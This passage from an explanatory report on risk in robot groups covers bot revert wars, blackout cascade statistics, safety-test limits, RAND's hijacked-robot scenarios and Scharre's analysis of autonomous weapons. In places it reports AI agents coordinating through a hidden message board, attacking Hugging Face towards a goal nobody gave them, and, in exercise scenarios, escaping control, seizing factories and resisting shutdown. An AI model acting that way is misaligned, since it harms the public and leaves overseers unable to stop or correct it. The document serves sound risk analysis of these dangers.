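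Such link maintenance accounted for 95.8% of the 561,936 reverts between bots that Geiger and Halfaker found on articles in seven languages. In 93.9% of all reverts, the reverted bot did not revert the other bot back on the same article. They concluded that at most 4% of the reverts were real conflict, and probably only about 0.5%.

Some of the fights between Wikipedia bots were real. FrescoBot shortened links on lists of mathematicians, and Mathbot kept restoring the longer form. They did this 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed. In July 2016 a bug caused CyberBot II to damage references while still logging the edits as rescuing sources. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, CyberBot II repeated it, and the two made 396 reverts on 15 pages. The developer switched off CyberBot II and fixed the bug once people pointed it out.

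Geiger and Halfaker have the better case on how common conflict was, because a count of reverts cannot distinguish conflict from routine maintenance. Both had worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia, but they published their data and code for others to check. The cases of real conflict still show that two harmless programs can undo each other's work for years. However, neither study had people forecast what the bots would do, so neither measured how unpredictability changes as a group grows.

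### Thresholds and small differences

Many machines, including some robots, respond abruptly when a measurement passes a limit. The invented power lines survived the loss of a neighbour when each carried 60 units, but not when each carried 70. In the Bristol radio swarm, one neighbour more or less could determine whether a robot drove on or turned round. A single lost radio message could therefore send the robot in the opposite direction, where it would meet different neighbours.

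Small errors can also grow steadily without any threshold. Suppose an error in a robot's estimated position starts at $\delta_0$ and doubles every five seconds as the robots react to one another. After $t$ seconds it is

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0 \, 2^{t/5}.$$

An error of one millimetre in the starting position grows to about a metre in 50 seconds. Measuring the position ten times as precisely would delay this by only about 17 seconds. Yasseri compares such systems to the weather, which is also sensitive to small changes and impossible to measure exactly.

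Some robot groups, such as the one-sensor robots, do not magnify errors like this. Small differences can even help, as they did when the two simulated robots blocked a doorway by arriving at exactly the same moment. An engineer therefore has to find out which small differences matter, and may not know where to look until the group has gone wrong.

### How far one failure spreads

The simplest model of a cascade is a branching process. Each failure causes $r$ further failures on average, and each of those also causes $r$ on average. If $r$ is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

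$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}.$$

The table gives the expected total for three values of $r$. The figures in the last two columns also depend on the assumption that the number of failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of rare, independent events. The standard deviation measures how widely the totals vary.

| Average further failures, $r$ | Expected total | Standard deviation | Chance that the first failure causes no others |
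|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 1,000 | 37% |

When $r$ is 0.99, more than a third of cascades stop at the first failure, but a few are so large that the average is 100 failures. Someone who had seen only a handful of cascades would probably expect the next one to be small.

It is also hard to measure $r$ accurately enough to predict the total number of failures. If $r$ were 0.9 and engineers counted how many others each of 100 failures caused, their estimate would typically be off by about 0.1. The expected total is five if $r$ is 0.8, but infinite if $r$ is 1.

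When $r$ is above 1, a cascade can still die out by luck, but otherwise it grows until little is left to fail. If $r$ is 1.5, about 42% of cascades die out. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) explains that the model then produces two separate groups of outcomes, small failures and very large ones. Two identical systems could start with the same fault and end in different groups.

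Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, show how $r$ depends on load. Their model has $n$ components whose starting loads lie at random between $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$. A component fails when its load passes a limit, and each failure adds a load $P$ to every other component. If the limit equals $L_{\max}$, then for a large number of components

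$$r \approx \frac{nP}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}.$$

With 1,000 components, loads between 0 and 100, and 0.05 units added by each failure, $r$ is 0.5. If demand rises until the lightest load is 50, $r$ doubles to 1, even though the components and their limits have not changed.

In a robot group, $r$ might be the average number of cars that one stalled car blocks, or the average number of agents that copy one agent's mistake. It would change with traffic or with how many agents read each message, so a value measured on a quiet day could be far too low on a busy one. The model also treats each failure's effects as independent, which would not hold for robots crowded into the same street.

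### Why very large blackouts are not freak events

In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large events are far more common than a bell curve would allow. Dobson and colleagues found this pattern in records of North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998, and other researchers had found it in Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China. The probability of a blackout of size $x$ roughly followed a power law,

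$$p(x) \propto x^{-a},$$

with $a$ between 1.3 and 2. If $a$ is 2, blackouts above a given size are only ten times as common as blackouts above ten times that size. Standard risk analyses that treat failures as independent imply an exponential distribution instead. In that case, blackouts above the average size would be about 8,000 times as common as those above ten times the average.

If the cost of a blackout is proportional to its size and $a$ is 2, blackouts that cut off 100,000 to a million customers cost as much in total over the long run as those that cut off 10,000 to 100,000. In the western North American grid, large blackouts posed an even greater risk than medium-sized ones, according to *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016).

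Researchers disagree about the cause. In the branching model, a power law appears when $r$ is close to 1, and Dobson and colleagues suggest that grids drift towards this point. While blackouts are rare, companies save money by letting demand grow without adding much capacity. After a large blackout they strengthen the grid, and the process starts again. Physicists call such a drift self-organised criticality. The drift occurred in Dobson and colleagues' simulation, where some ways of preventing small blackouts eventually made large ones more frequent. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* objects that it is unclear how a real grid would reach the critical point on its own.

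Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020) give a simpler explanation in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*. City sizes are heavy-tailed, with many small towns and a few enormous cities. When line failures split a grid into islands, an island that includes a very large city may be short of power roughly in proportion to that city's population. American blackout sizes, measured in customers, have a similar tail to American city sizes. When the researchers made the simulated city sizes less extreme, the heavy tail in blackout sizes disappeared.

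Nesti and colleagues also simulated the German grid. Even when it was heavily loaded, 90% of blackouts involved only one split in the network, whereas a branching process would be expected to involve many small steps. This supports their explanation, though the German network was too small to produce the heavy tail. They argue that strengthening the grid would only modestly reduce the chance of a very large blackout, and that helping customers get through one with local generation and storage may be better.

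Even the shape of the distribution is in doubt. *Distributions of large-scale power outages* (Zaretzki, Briggs and colleagues) found that a log-normal distribution fitted American outages from 1984 to 2006 better than a power law. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. Large events are much more common than under an ordinary bell curve, but the most extreme are rarer than under a power law. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) explains that the two are hard to tell apart because they differ most among the largest events, which are so few that their numbers fluctuate widely.

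The evidence that large blackouts are more common than they would be if failures were independent is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one cause. No robot fleet has decades of comparable records, so it would be premature to assume that robot failures follow the same pattern. If Nesti and colleagues are right, a company's stoppages might be heavy-tailed simply because it runs far more vehicles in some cities than in others, whereas if the branching explanation is right, the danger comes from running the group too close to its limits.

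### Many robots failing for one reason

In a common-mode failure, a shared weakness can stop many robots at once, even if no failure spreads from one to another. This can make the average misleading.

Two fleets of 100 robots each average one robot failure per day. In fleet A, every robot has a 1% chance of failing each day, independently of the others. In fleet B, nothing fails on 99% of days, but on the other 1% a shared fault stops all 100 robots. Fleet A would have ten or more failures on the same day less than once in ten million days, while fleet B would stop completely three or four times a year.

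An operator who watched fleet B for a month would have a 74% chance of seeing no failures, and might conclude that it was the safer fleet. Real fleets fall between the two. Robotaxis break down one at a time for ordinary reasons, but when traffic signals went dark in San Francisco, many of them ended up in the same queue for help.

Shared weaknesses are hard to find in advance because they often lie outside the robot, for example in a map, a mobile network, a software library or an assumption about what a traffic signal will do. According to Dobson and colleagues, power grid planners sometimes allow for common causes, but generally analyse the first few likely failures and not a long cascade of unlikely ones. The researchers add that large blackouts often come from combinations of failures that engineers did not expect, because engineers have already dealt with the failures they did expect.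 A well-run robot group would have the same problem, with fewer failures but more unusual ones.

Using several programs reduces the chance that every robot fails at once, but it creates more combinations to test. A fleet with one program has one kind of pairing between robots, while a fleet with five has 15. Yasseri gives the example of driverless cars trained in Germany meeting cars trained in Italy at a junction, where each might misread what the other will do.

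### How long a safety test has to last

Suppose dangerous failures happen at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $T$ hours of testing is

$$e^{-\lambda T},$$

which falls to about 5% when $\lambda T = 3$. After $T$ hours without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about $3/T$. If the test includes one failure, the limit rises to about $4.7/T$.

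The safety monitor that Giacomossi and colleagues designed for search drones is meant to keep uncontrolled crashes below $10^{-7}$ per hour. Showing this by test flights alone would take about 30 million flight hours without an uncontrolled crash. That would take one drone about 3,400 years, or 100 drones flying day and night about 34 years.

Failures of the whole group take even longer to rule out. If 100 drones fly together for an hour, they provide 100 hours of evidence about individual drones but only one about the swarm. To show that a swarm loses control less than once in ten million hours, a developer would need to fly 100 swarms continuously for 34 years.

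The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same and that the test conditions match those in which people will use the robots. Neither assumption is likely to hold for long. A new version of the software may behave differently, so hours logged with the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. Many hours of ordinary operation may also not include the rare event that causes a failure. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving continuously would cover almost nine million hours in a year. If a large blackout hit its city once every five years on average, the fleet would have an 82% chance of going the whole year without one.

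Engineers can get evidence faster by deliberately creating dangerous situations, as Phillips and colleagues did with their 140 forced collisions. The system avoided all of them, which by the same rule supports an upper limit of about 2% on the share of such collisions it would miss. This result applies only to the kind of collision the researchers thought to force. Engineers can also prove mathematically that a simple program obeys its specification, but the proof will not show whether the specification left something out.

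### Whether serious accidents are inevitable

Perrow's normal accident theory holds that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. He developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators there saw a light indicating that a valve had received the command to close and assumed the valve was closed, but it was open and the reactor was losing cooling water.

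Perrow's theory depends on interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that operators have no time to work out what is happening. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so most mistakes there can wait until somebody sorts them out. A nuclear plant has both features, and Perrow calls its accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system works, not because they happen often. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds parts that can interact.

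By this measure, a cloakroom swarm would be closer to the university, and a dense swarm of fast drones to the nuclear plant.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied to Perrow. They studied organisations that ran complex, dangerous technology with very few serious accidents, such as American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These organisations trained constantly, had people check one another's work, and encouraged staff to report their own mistakes. In an emergency, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, whatever their rank. This partly answers Perrow's worry about who should make decisions in such systems.

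The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because high-reliability researchers do not claim that accidents are impossible and Perrow does not say how often they must happen. Without a stated frequency, his theory is hard to refute, since a supporter can answer any good record by saying that the accident has not happened yet. Under the rule for testing, thirty years without a disaster support an upper limit of only about one disaster every ten years, so the record rarely settles the matter.

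Perrow is more convincing about the limits of adding safety devices, and his critics are more convincing about how much good management can change. OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board on 27 June and let the test continue. An organisation that took near misses seriously might have stopped it, and the danger could be seen without a theory of complexity. But high-reliability methods depend on people who know their equipment from long experience. That experience is harder to build when the robots' software changes every few weeks, and it cannot help once events move as fast as they did in Spain.

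### Predictable averages and unpredictable events

The main objection to calling robot groups unpredictable is that their average behaviour may be easy to predict even when nobody can say what any one member will do. Suppose each robot in a room independently spends half its time on the left-hand side. With 100 robots, about 50 will be there at any moment, typically give or take five, or 10% of that number. With 10,000 robots, about 5,000 will be there, give or take 50, or 1%. Adding robots makes the proportion on the left more predictable, even though it also multiplies the number of states the group can be in.

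Swarm researchers make use of this. Jin and colleagues describe a swarm by its density $\rho$, the number of robots per unit of area, instead of by the position of each robot. For robots engaged in a particular activity, such as searching, the density changes according to

$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} = -\nabla \cdot (u\rho) + \nabla \cdot (D \nabla \rho) + R.$$

The first term on the right describes robots moving in a common direction at velocity $u$, perhaps towards a target. The second describes robots spreading out from crowded places at a rate set by $D$. The third, $R$, accounts for robots that switch from one activity to another. The equation can predict how many robots will reach an area, but not which ones. It is exact only for an infinitely large swarm, so it is less accurate for a group of ten.

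Surprise can also fade with experience, since anyone who has watched the one-sensor robots form a ring can expect it next time. Vega and Nowzari point out that behaviour may seem impossible to derive from a system's parts only because the observer does not understand the system well enough.

The objection is sound for groups whose members act fairly independently, but it weakens quickly when their behaviour has a common cause. If the correlation between each pair of robots is just 0.01, the average behaviour of 10,000 robots is only about as steady as that of 99 independent ones, and adding more robots makes it almost no steadier.

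Heavy tails make the consequences even harder to predict. Researchers can use grid statistics to estimate how often a blackout above a certain size will occur, which helps a government decide how much emergency equipment to buy. But an operator can't use them to predict whether a particular fault will spread. Carreras and colleagues found that even the average size of blackouts varied greatly from year to year, because one very large event can outweigh all the others. The estimates for grids also rest on decades of records from systems that change slowly, while a robot fleet may receive new software many times before its first serious failure.

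## Could a robot group out of control cause a catastrophe?

None of the robot groups described so far has killed people on a large scale, but two papers suggest how one might. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, describes an enemy or an AI system hijacking large numbers of robots. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes many autonomous weapons attacking the wrong targets because they share a fault. Neither scenario requires the robots to organise themselves.

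### RAND's hijacked robots

Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an enemy. RAND released their paper in April 2025, according to The Sociable's *A cyberattack or software update could trigger a robot insurgency* (2025), and published the current edition that September.

The paper classifies the danger by who controls the robots. One person might use them to stalk or assault someone, extort money or, at worst, cause a single mass-casualty event. An organised group might cause several such events, and a hostile state might wage something close to a war with robots already working inside the United States. The paper counts only the worst acts of groups and states as catastrophic.

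In one detailed scenario, hijacked machines attack the area around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, causing explosions at fuel stores and blocking roads and railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of US container shipping capacity. Repairs might be slow, because robots could by then have replaced many of the people trained to do them.

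The worst scenarios depend on robots that can move around, handle objects skilfully and run advanced AI onboard. Many of these robots would also have to share a weakness that lets an attacker in. The attacker would use artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. The paper acknowledges that experts disagree about when AGI will exist, and it does not estimate how likely such an attack is.

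One way to show how numerous robots are becoming is to compare projected worldwide numbers of mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones with the size of the US government's civilian and military workforce. This comparison is weak because it counts a small warehouse robot the same as a driverless lorry and includes robots far from the United States.

Vermeer and colleagues recommend that manufacturers design robots to be safe and secure them against tampering, and that governments regulate the remaining risks. They also suggest that a robot should have only the abilities its job requires, since a hacked vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. Their examples of possible rules include:

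- keeping AGI out of the software that controls mobile robots;
- allowing software updates only by cable, at authorised charging stations;
- blocking wireless signals except those from authorised controllers;
- requiring a remote shutdown mode in which a robot avoids people first and critical infrastructure second, then goes somewhere safe to await repair.

Some of these rules have drawbacks. Attackers would want to control any signal that can shut down every robot. Updating robots by cable would stop someone from sending them false software by radio, but if the manufacturer's own update were corrupt, each robot would still load it at its next charge. Limiting a robot's abilities is more dependable because it reduces the harm whatever goes wrong, but it conflicts with what buyers want from humanoids, which is one machine that can do many jobs. Vermeer and colleagues accept that most restrictions,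 and perhaps all, would have an economic cost.

### The same fault in many weapons

An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person approving each one. Scharre, who works at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues that the damage from a faulty weapon depends on what it carries, how far and fast it can attack, and how long people take to correct it.

The HARM missile and the Harpy both home in on radar signals. The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, so its crew has to launch it at a known or likely target. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would be more likely to find a friendly radar, but it could destroy only one because it crashes into its target. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking until it ran out of them.

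Identical weapons are likely to share any software fault. Scharre therefore argues that armed forces should consider the total damage that all weapons of one type could do if they failed together. In a simplified version of his argument, $N$ weapons with the same fault each make $r$ wrongful attacks an hour and carry $m$ missiles. If people take $t$ hours to stop them, the number of wrongful attacks is

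$$W = N \times \min(rt,\; m).$$

In a hypothetical example, 50 drones carry four missiles each, and each drone makes two wrongful attacks an hour. If people stop the drones after six minutes, they will have made about 10 wrongful attacks. After an hour they will have made 100, and after two hours they will have made 200 and run out of missiles. Requiring a person to approve each attack would give the operators a chance to stop the drones after the first mistakes.

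This is a worst case, because it assumes that every drone keeps encountering things that trigger the fault. Scharre argues that people are less likely to fail this way, since thousands of soldiers would rarely make exactly the same mistake at once.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Scharre's main military example is the Patriot, an American air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq.

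On 24 March 2003, a Patriot air-defence system mistook a British Tornado jet for an anti-radar missile. A separate system for recognising friendly aircraft should have prevented the mistake, but it had often performed badly in training. The Patriot needed its operator's approval to fire. The operator accepted the identification, and the Patriot shot down the Tornado, killing its crew.

The Army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April, one falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the system to "ready" to prepare for an attack, but either did not know or had forgotten that it was set to fire automatically. It launched a missile at once, which hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why the missile had homed in on that aircraft.

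These were two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion, or 18%. But 60 Patriot batteries were operating while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so there were probably millions of occasions on which a battery could have mistaken a friendly aircraft for a threat. If a system wrongly fires once in a million such occasions, two million occasions would produce two shootdowns on average.

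The incidents are good evidence that rare errors become likely when a weapon has enough opportunities to make them. They are weaker evidence for Scharre's larger claim, because the two shootdowns happened nine days apart and had largely different causes, and there was no wave of wrongful attacks.

The Tornado case also shows that human approval can fail. An Army investigation criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question", which suggests that people with the same training can share a weakness too. Scharre accepts that a person may not prevent the first mistake, but argues that human control is valuable because it can prevent further ones.

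*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that such accidents stem from how armed forces buy software, often leaving development to contractors and giving the soldiers who will use the system little say. The Patriot case fits this well, since the problem with recognising friendly aircraft had appeared in training long before anyone fired at the Tornado.

Scharre gives a better example of a shared fault. According to a retired general, eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had not revealed the problem. The Air Force nearly lost the aircraft, but the fault did not make them attack anything.

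### What a catastrophe would require

A robot group would have to meet five conditions to cause a catastrophe:

1. Enough of the robots can reach people or important equipment and do serious damage.
2. A fault, an order or a goal affects many of them at about the same time.
3. People cannot stop them in time.
4. The robots have the power, repairs and network connections they need for as long as the harm takes.
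5. The harm is very large, either directly or because of how people respond.

If the five conditions were independent and each had an even chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be about 3%. But they are not independent. For example, an AI system that could take over many robots would probably also be good at preventing people from stopping them.

### How many capable robots there are

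Factories had five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The other figures below, from the federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), are annual sales reported by a sample of 238 suppliers, so they do not count all the robots in use.

| Type of robot | Number | What limits the harm it could do |
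|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 5 million in operation | Most are arms fixed in place |
| Consumer | Almost 34.2 million sold in 2025 | Most are small household machines |
| Professional service | Almost 250,000 sold in 2025 | Many carry goods, guide visitors or clean floors |
| Full-size humanoid | About 7,000 sold in 2025 | Many need a person to operate them remotely |

Humanoids most closely resemble the robots in RAND's worst scenarios, but suppliers sold almost 5,000 consumer robots for every humanoid. The federation adds that most current uses of humanoids are specialised, and that maintenance costs, missing safety standards and a weak business case are holding back sales. It represents the robotics industry, so it has little reason to understate the market.

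These numbers could change quickly. If humanoid sales doubled every year from 7,000 in 2025, the total sold would pass a million in 2032. No robot maker has promised such growth, but the current shortage of capable robots is not a permanent safeguard.

Driverless cars are already heavy and fast enough to kill. Waymo had about 3,000 of them at the time of the San Francisco blackout, which is enough to cause serious harm in a city but far fewer than the millions in RAND's warning.

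Military drones matter more for Scharre's argument because many are already armed. The federation's releases include no figure for them, and even a total would not settle the question, because it would combine drones that people fly with drones that choose their own targets. Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons generally did not yet exist, although he counted the Harpy as one. His scenario depends mainly on how many armed drones share the same targeting software and can fire without approval.

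### Whether a fault could spread and people could stop it

Identical machines can all fail at once, as the F-22s did, and an attacker can exploit a similar shared weakness. In 2015, two hackers revealed that they could remotely control the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars on the road.

Variety among robots limits how many a single fault can affect. The federation's sample included 238 suppliers, so one faulty update is unlikely to affect most of the world's service robots. The risk would grow if a few manufacturers dominated the market, or if many used the same robot foundation model, a general-purpose AI model trained to control robots. Vermeer and colleagues are especially worried about American dependence on Chinese suppliers.

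RAND also tested whether a government could stop hijacked machines. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants advised a fictional US president. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The scenario then moved forward a week, and participants learned that AI agents beyond anyone's control were responsible and had begun taking over factories.

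Participants judged that the US government had little ability to shut down specific machines. It would first have to identify the compromised ones and then work with the companies that made or ran them, some of them abroad. Some participants suggested physical shutdown switches, since attackers could disable software switches, while others raised concerns about security and civil rights.

About a third of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were analysts. Their judgement is useful evidence about how prepared the government was in 2025, but the exercises do not show that such an attack is likely, because participants had to accept the scenario. Smith and colleagues write that they emphasised loss of control because people often describe its potential harm as very large, although it is unclear how it might happen.

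### Power, repairs and networks

Robots need electricity or fuel, and their motors and sensors wear out. Suppose they run for an average of 1,000 hours between breakdowns and nobody repairs them. After $t$ hours of continuous use, the share still working is

$$e^{-t/1000}.$$

If robots fail at random, after 1,000 hours on average, and are not repaired, about 98% still work after a day and 49% after 30 days. After a year, about 0.016% still work, or 160 of an original million. The 1,000 hours is an invented figure, but even if the robots were ten times as reliable, only about 42% would still work after a year.

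Batteries usually set a much shorter limit. People could cut off the electricity to a robot's charging station, though this might also cut off homes or hospitals on the same supply. In the RAND exercises, participants wanted to know more about the social and economic effects of such emergency measures before choosing them.

Some robots depend on remote operators or central servers, so cutting the network might stop them. But it could also remove the only way to send them a stop order. A robot with enough onboard computing power could continue without a network, which is one reason Vermeer and colleagues would limit computing power to what the job requires.

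Hijacked robots would need people to maintain them during a long campaign, or control of factories, spare parts and electricity. The second half of the RAND exercise assumes that AI agents have begun to take over factories. Even with five million industrial robots, factories still depend on people for maintenance and supplies, and most of these robots cannot move to repair anything else.

These limits make a long robot uprising implausible today, but they offer little protection against an attack like the one at the ports, which could do most of its damage on a single battery charge.

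### How a small number of robots could do great harm

Disruption can affect millions of people without killing many of them, as in the blackouts of 2003 and 2025. A stalled robot fleet would probably have to disrupt hospitals, water or food for much longer to cause a catastrophe. Far fewer robots could cause one if they were armed or near dangerous materials.

A mistake could also cause a catastrophe by starting a war. Scharre imagines an autonomous drone on patrol during an international crisis. It attacks a target that would be legitimate in wartime, although its commanders did not intend to start fighting. The attack might kill few people, but the other side could respond as if it had been deliberate.

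His closest historical example is a false alarm from an automated Soviet warning system. On 26 September 1983, the system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought that a real attack would involve more than five and reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. It is unclear what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. But the system could only inform people, who had a few minutes to question its report, whereas an autonomous weapon would have fired before they could do so.

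### Sceptics and worried researchers

*AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 report by CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, concluded that the commonly feared risks of autonomous weapons were low. It argued that these fears either didn't match the technology or ignored the fact that armed forces use weapons within a larger process that includes other decisions and checks.

The point about technology is dated because AI has advanced a great deal since 2018. The point about process is still reasonable, although the Patriot's several checks failed together when it shot down the Tornado.

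Sceptics can also point out that people make deadly mistakes without autonomous weapons. CNA (2018) reported that friendly fire caused 17% of US casualties in major combat operations in Iraq in 2003. A more accurate autonomous weapon might therefore save lives on average. This does not fully answer Scharre, because a weapon could make fewer mistakes overall and still make many at once.

Some researchers are more worried about the next decade than about the robots in use now. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026) argues that AI safety research has concentrated on systems that act digitally, while robot foundation models will probably come into wide use over the next ten years. The institute wants to develop ways to understand and control these models before that happens. It was founded to promote such research, so it has an interest in presenting the field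 as neglected. Still, starting before millions of robots are in use seems sensible.

*Embodied AI* (2025), a paper on AI systems that learn through physical action, describes robots that already deliver packages, patrol public places and help care for elderly people. It predicts that their abilities and uses will expand significantly. These robots work close to people, so a fault could injure someone even if the robots are too few or too weak to cause a catastrophe.

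The two sides disagree less about the present than their language suggests. The worried researchers base their argument mainly on future robots, and the federation's figures are for a market in which the most capable robots are still rare. They disagree mainly about how soon those robots will become common and whether safety measures will be ready by then.

### Accident, hijacking or a misaligned AI

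The five conditions could arise from an accident, a hostile takeover or a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The evidence is different for each of these three causes.

The evidence is strongest for accidents. Automatic devices have spread blackouts, robotaxis have blocked emergency crews, and Patriot missiles killed friendly pilots. But accidents are not directed at causing harm, and many faults make robots stop, so an accidental catastrophe would probably require weapons, dangerous materials or a tense military situation. The Patriot and F-22 cases involved faults and human errors rather than robots reacting to one another, so they do not show that self-organisation is especially dangerous.

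An attacker could direct robots to where they would do the most harm, so fewer of them might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The 2015 car hack showed that people can take over moving machines remotely. Nobody is known to have used a large group of hijacked robots to kill people on the scale that RAND describes. An attacker would still have to overcome differences between manufacturers and keep control long enough to do that much harm.

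A misaligned AI system could combine a harmful goal with the ability to adapt when people tried to stop it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated towards a target nobody had given them, but they did not control robots. Robots would let such agents act physically, but would need batteries and repairs. So far, the evidence that AI agents could direct robots to cause a catastrophe comes from scenarios and the behaviour of software agents.

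In the RAND exercises, the right response depended heavily on the cause. Participants thought an attack by China would call for a military response, whereas one by AI agents would require rapid cooperation with China to secure computer networks. Doing both would be very difficult, so participants looked for steps that would help in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.
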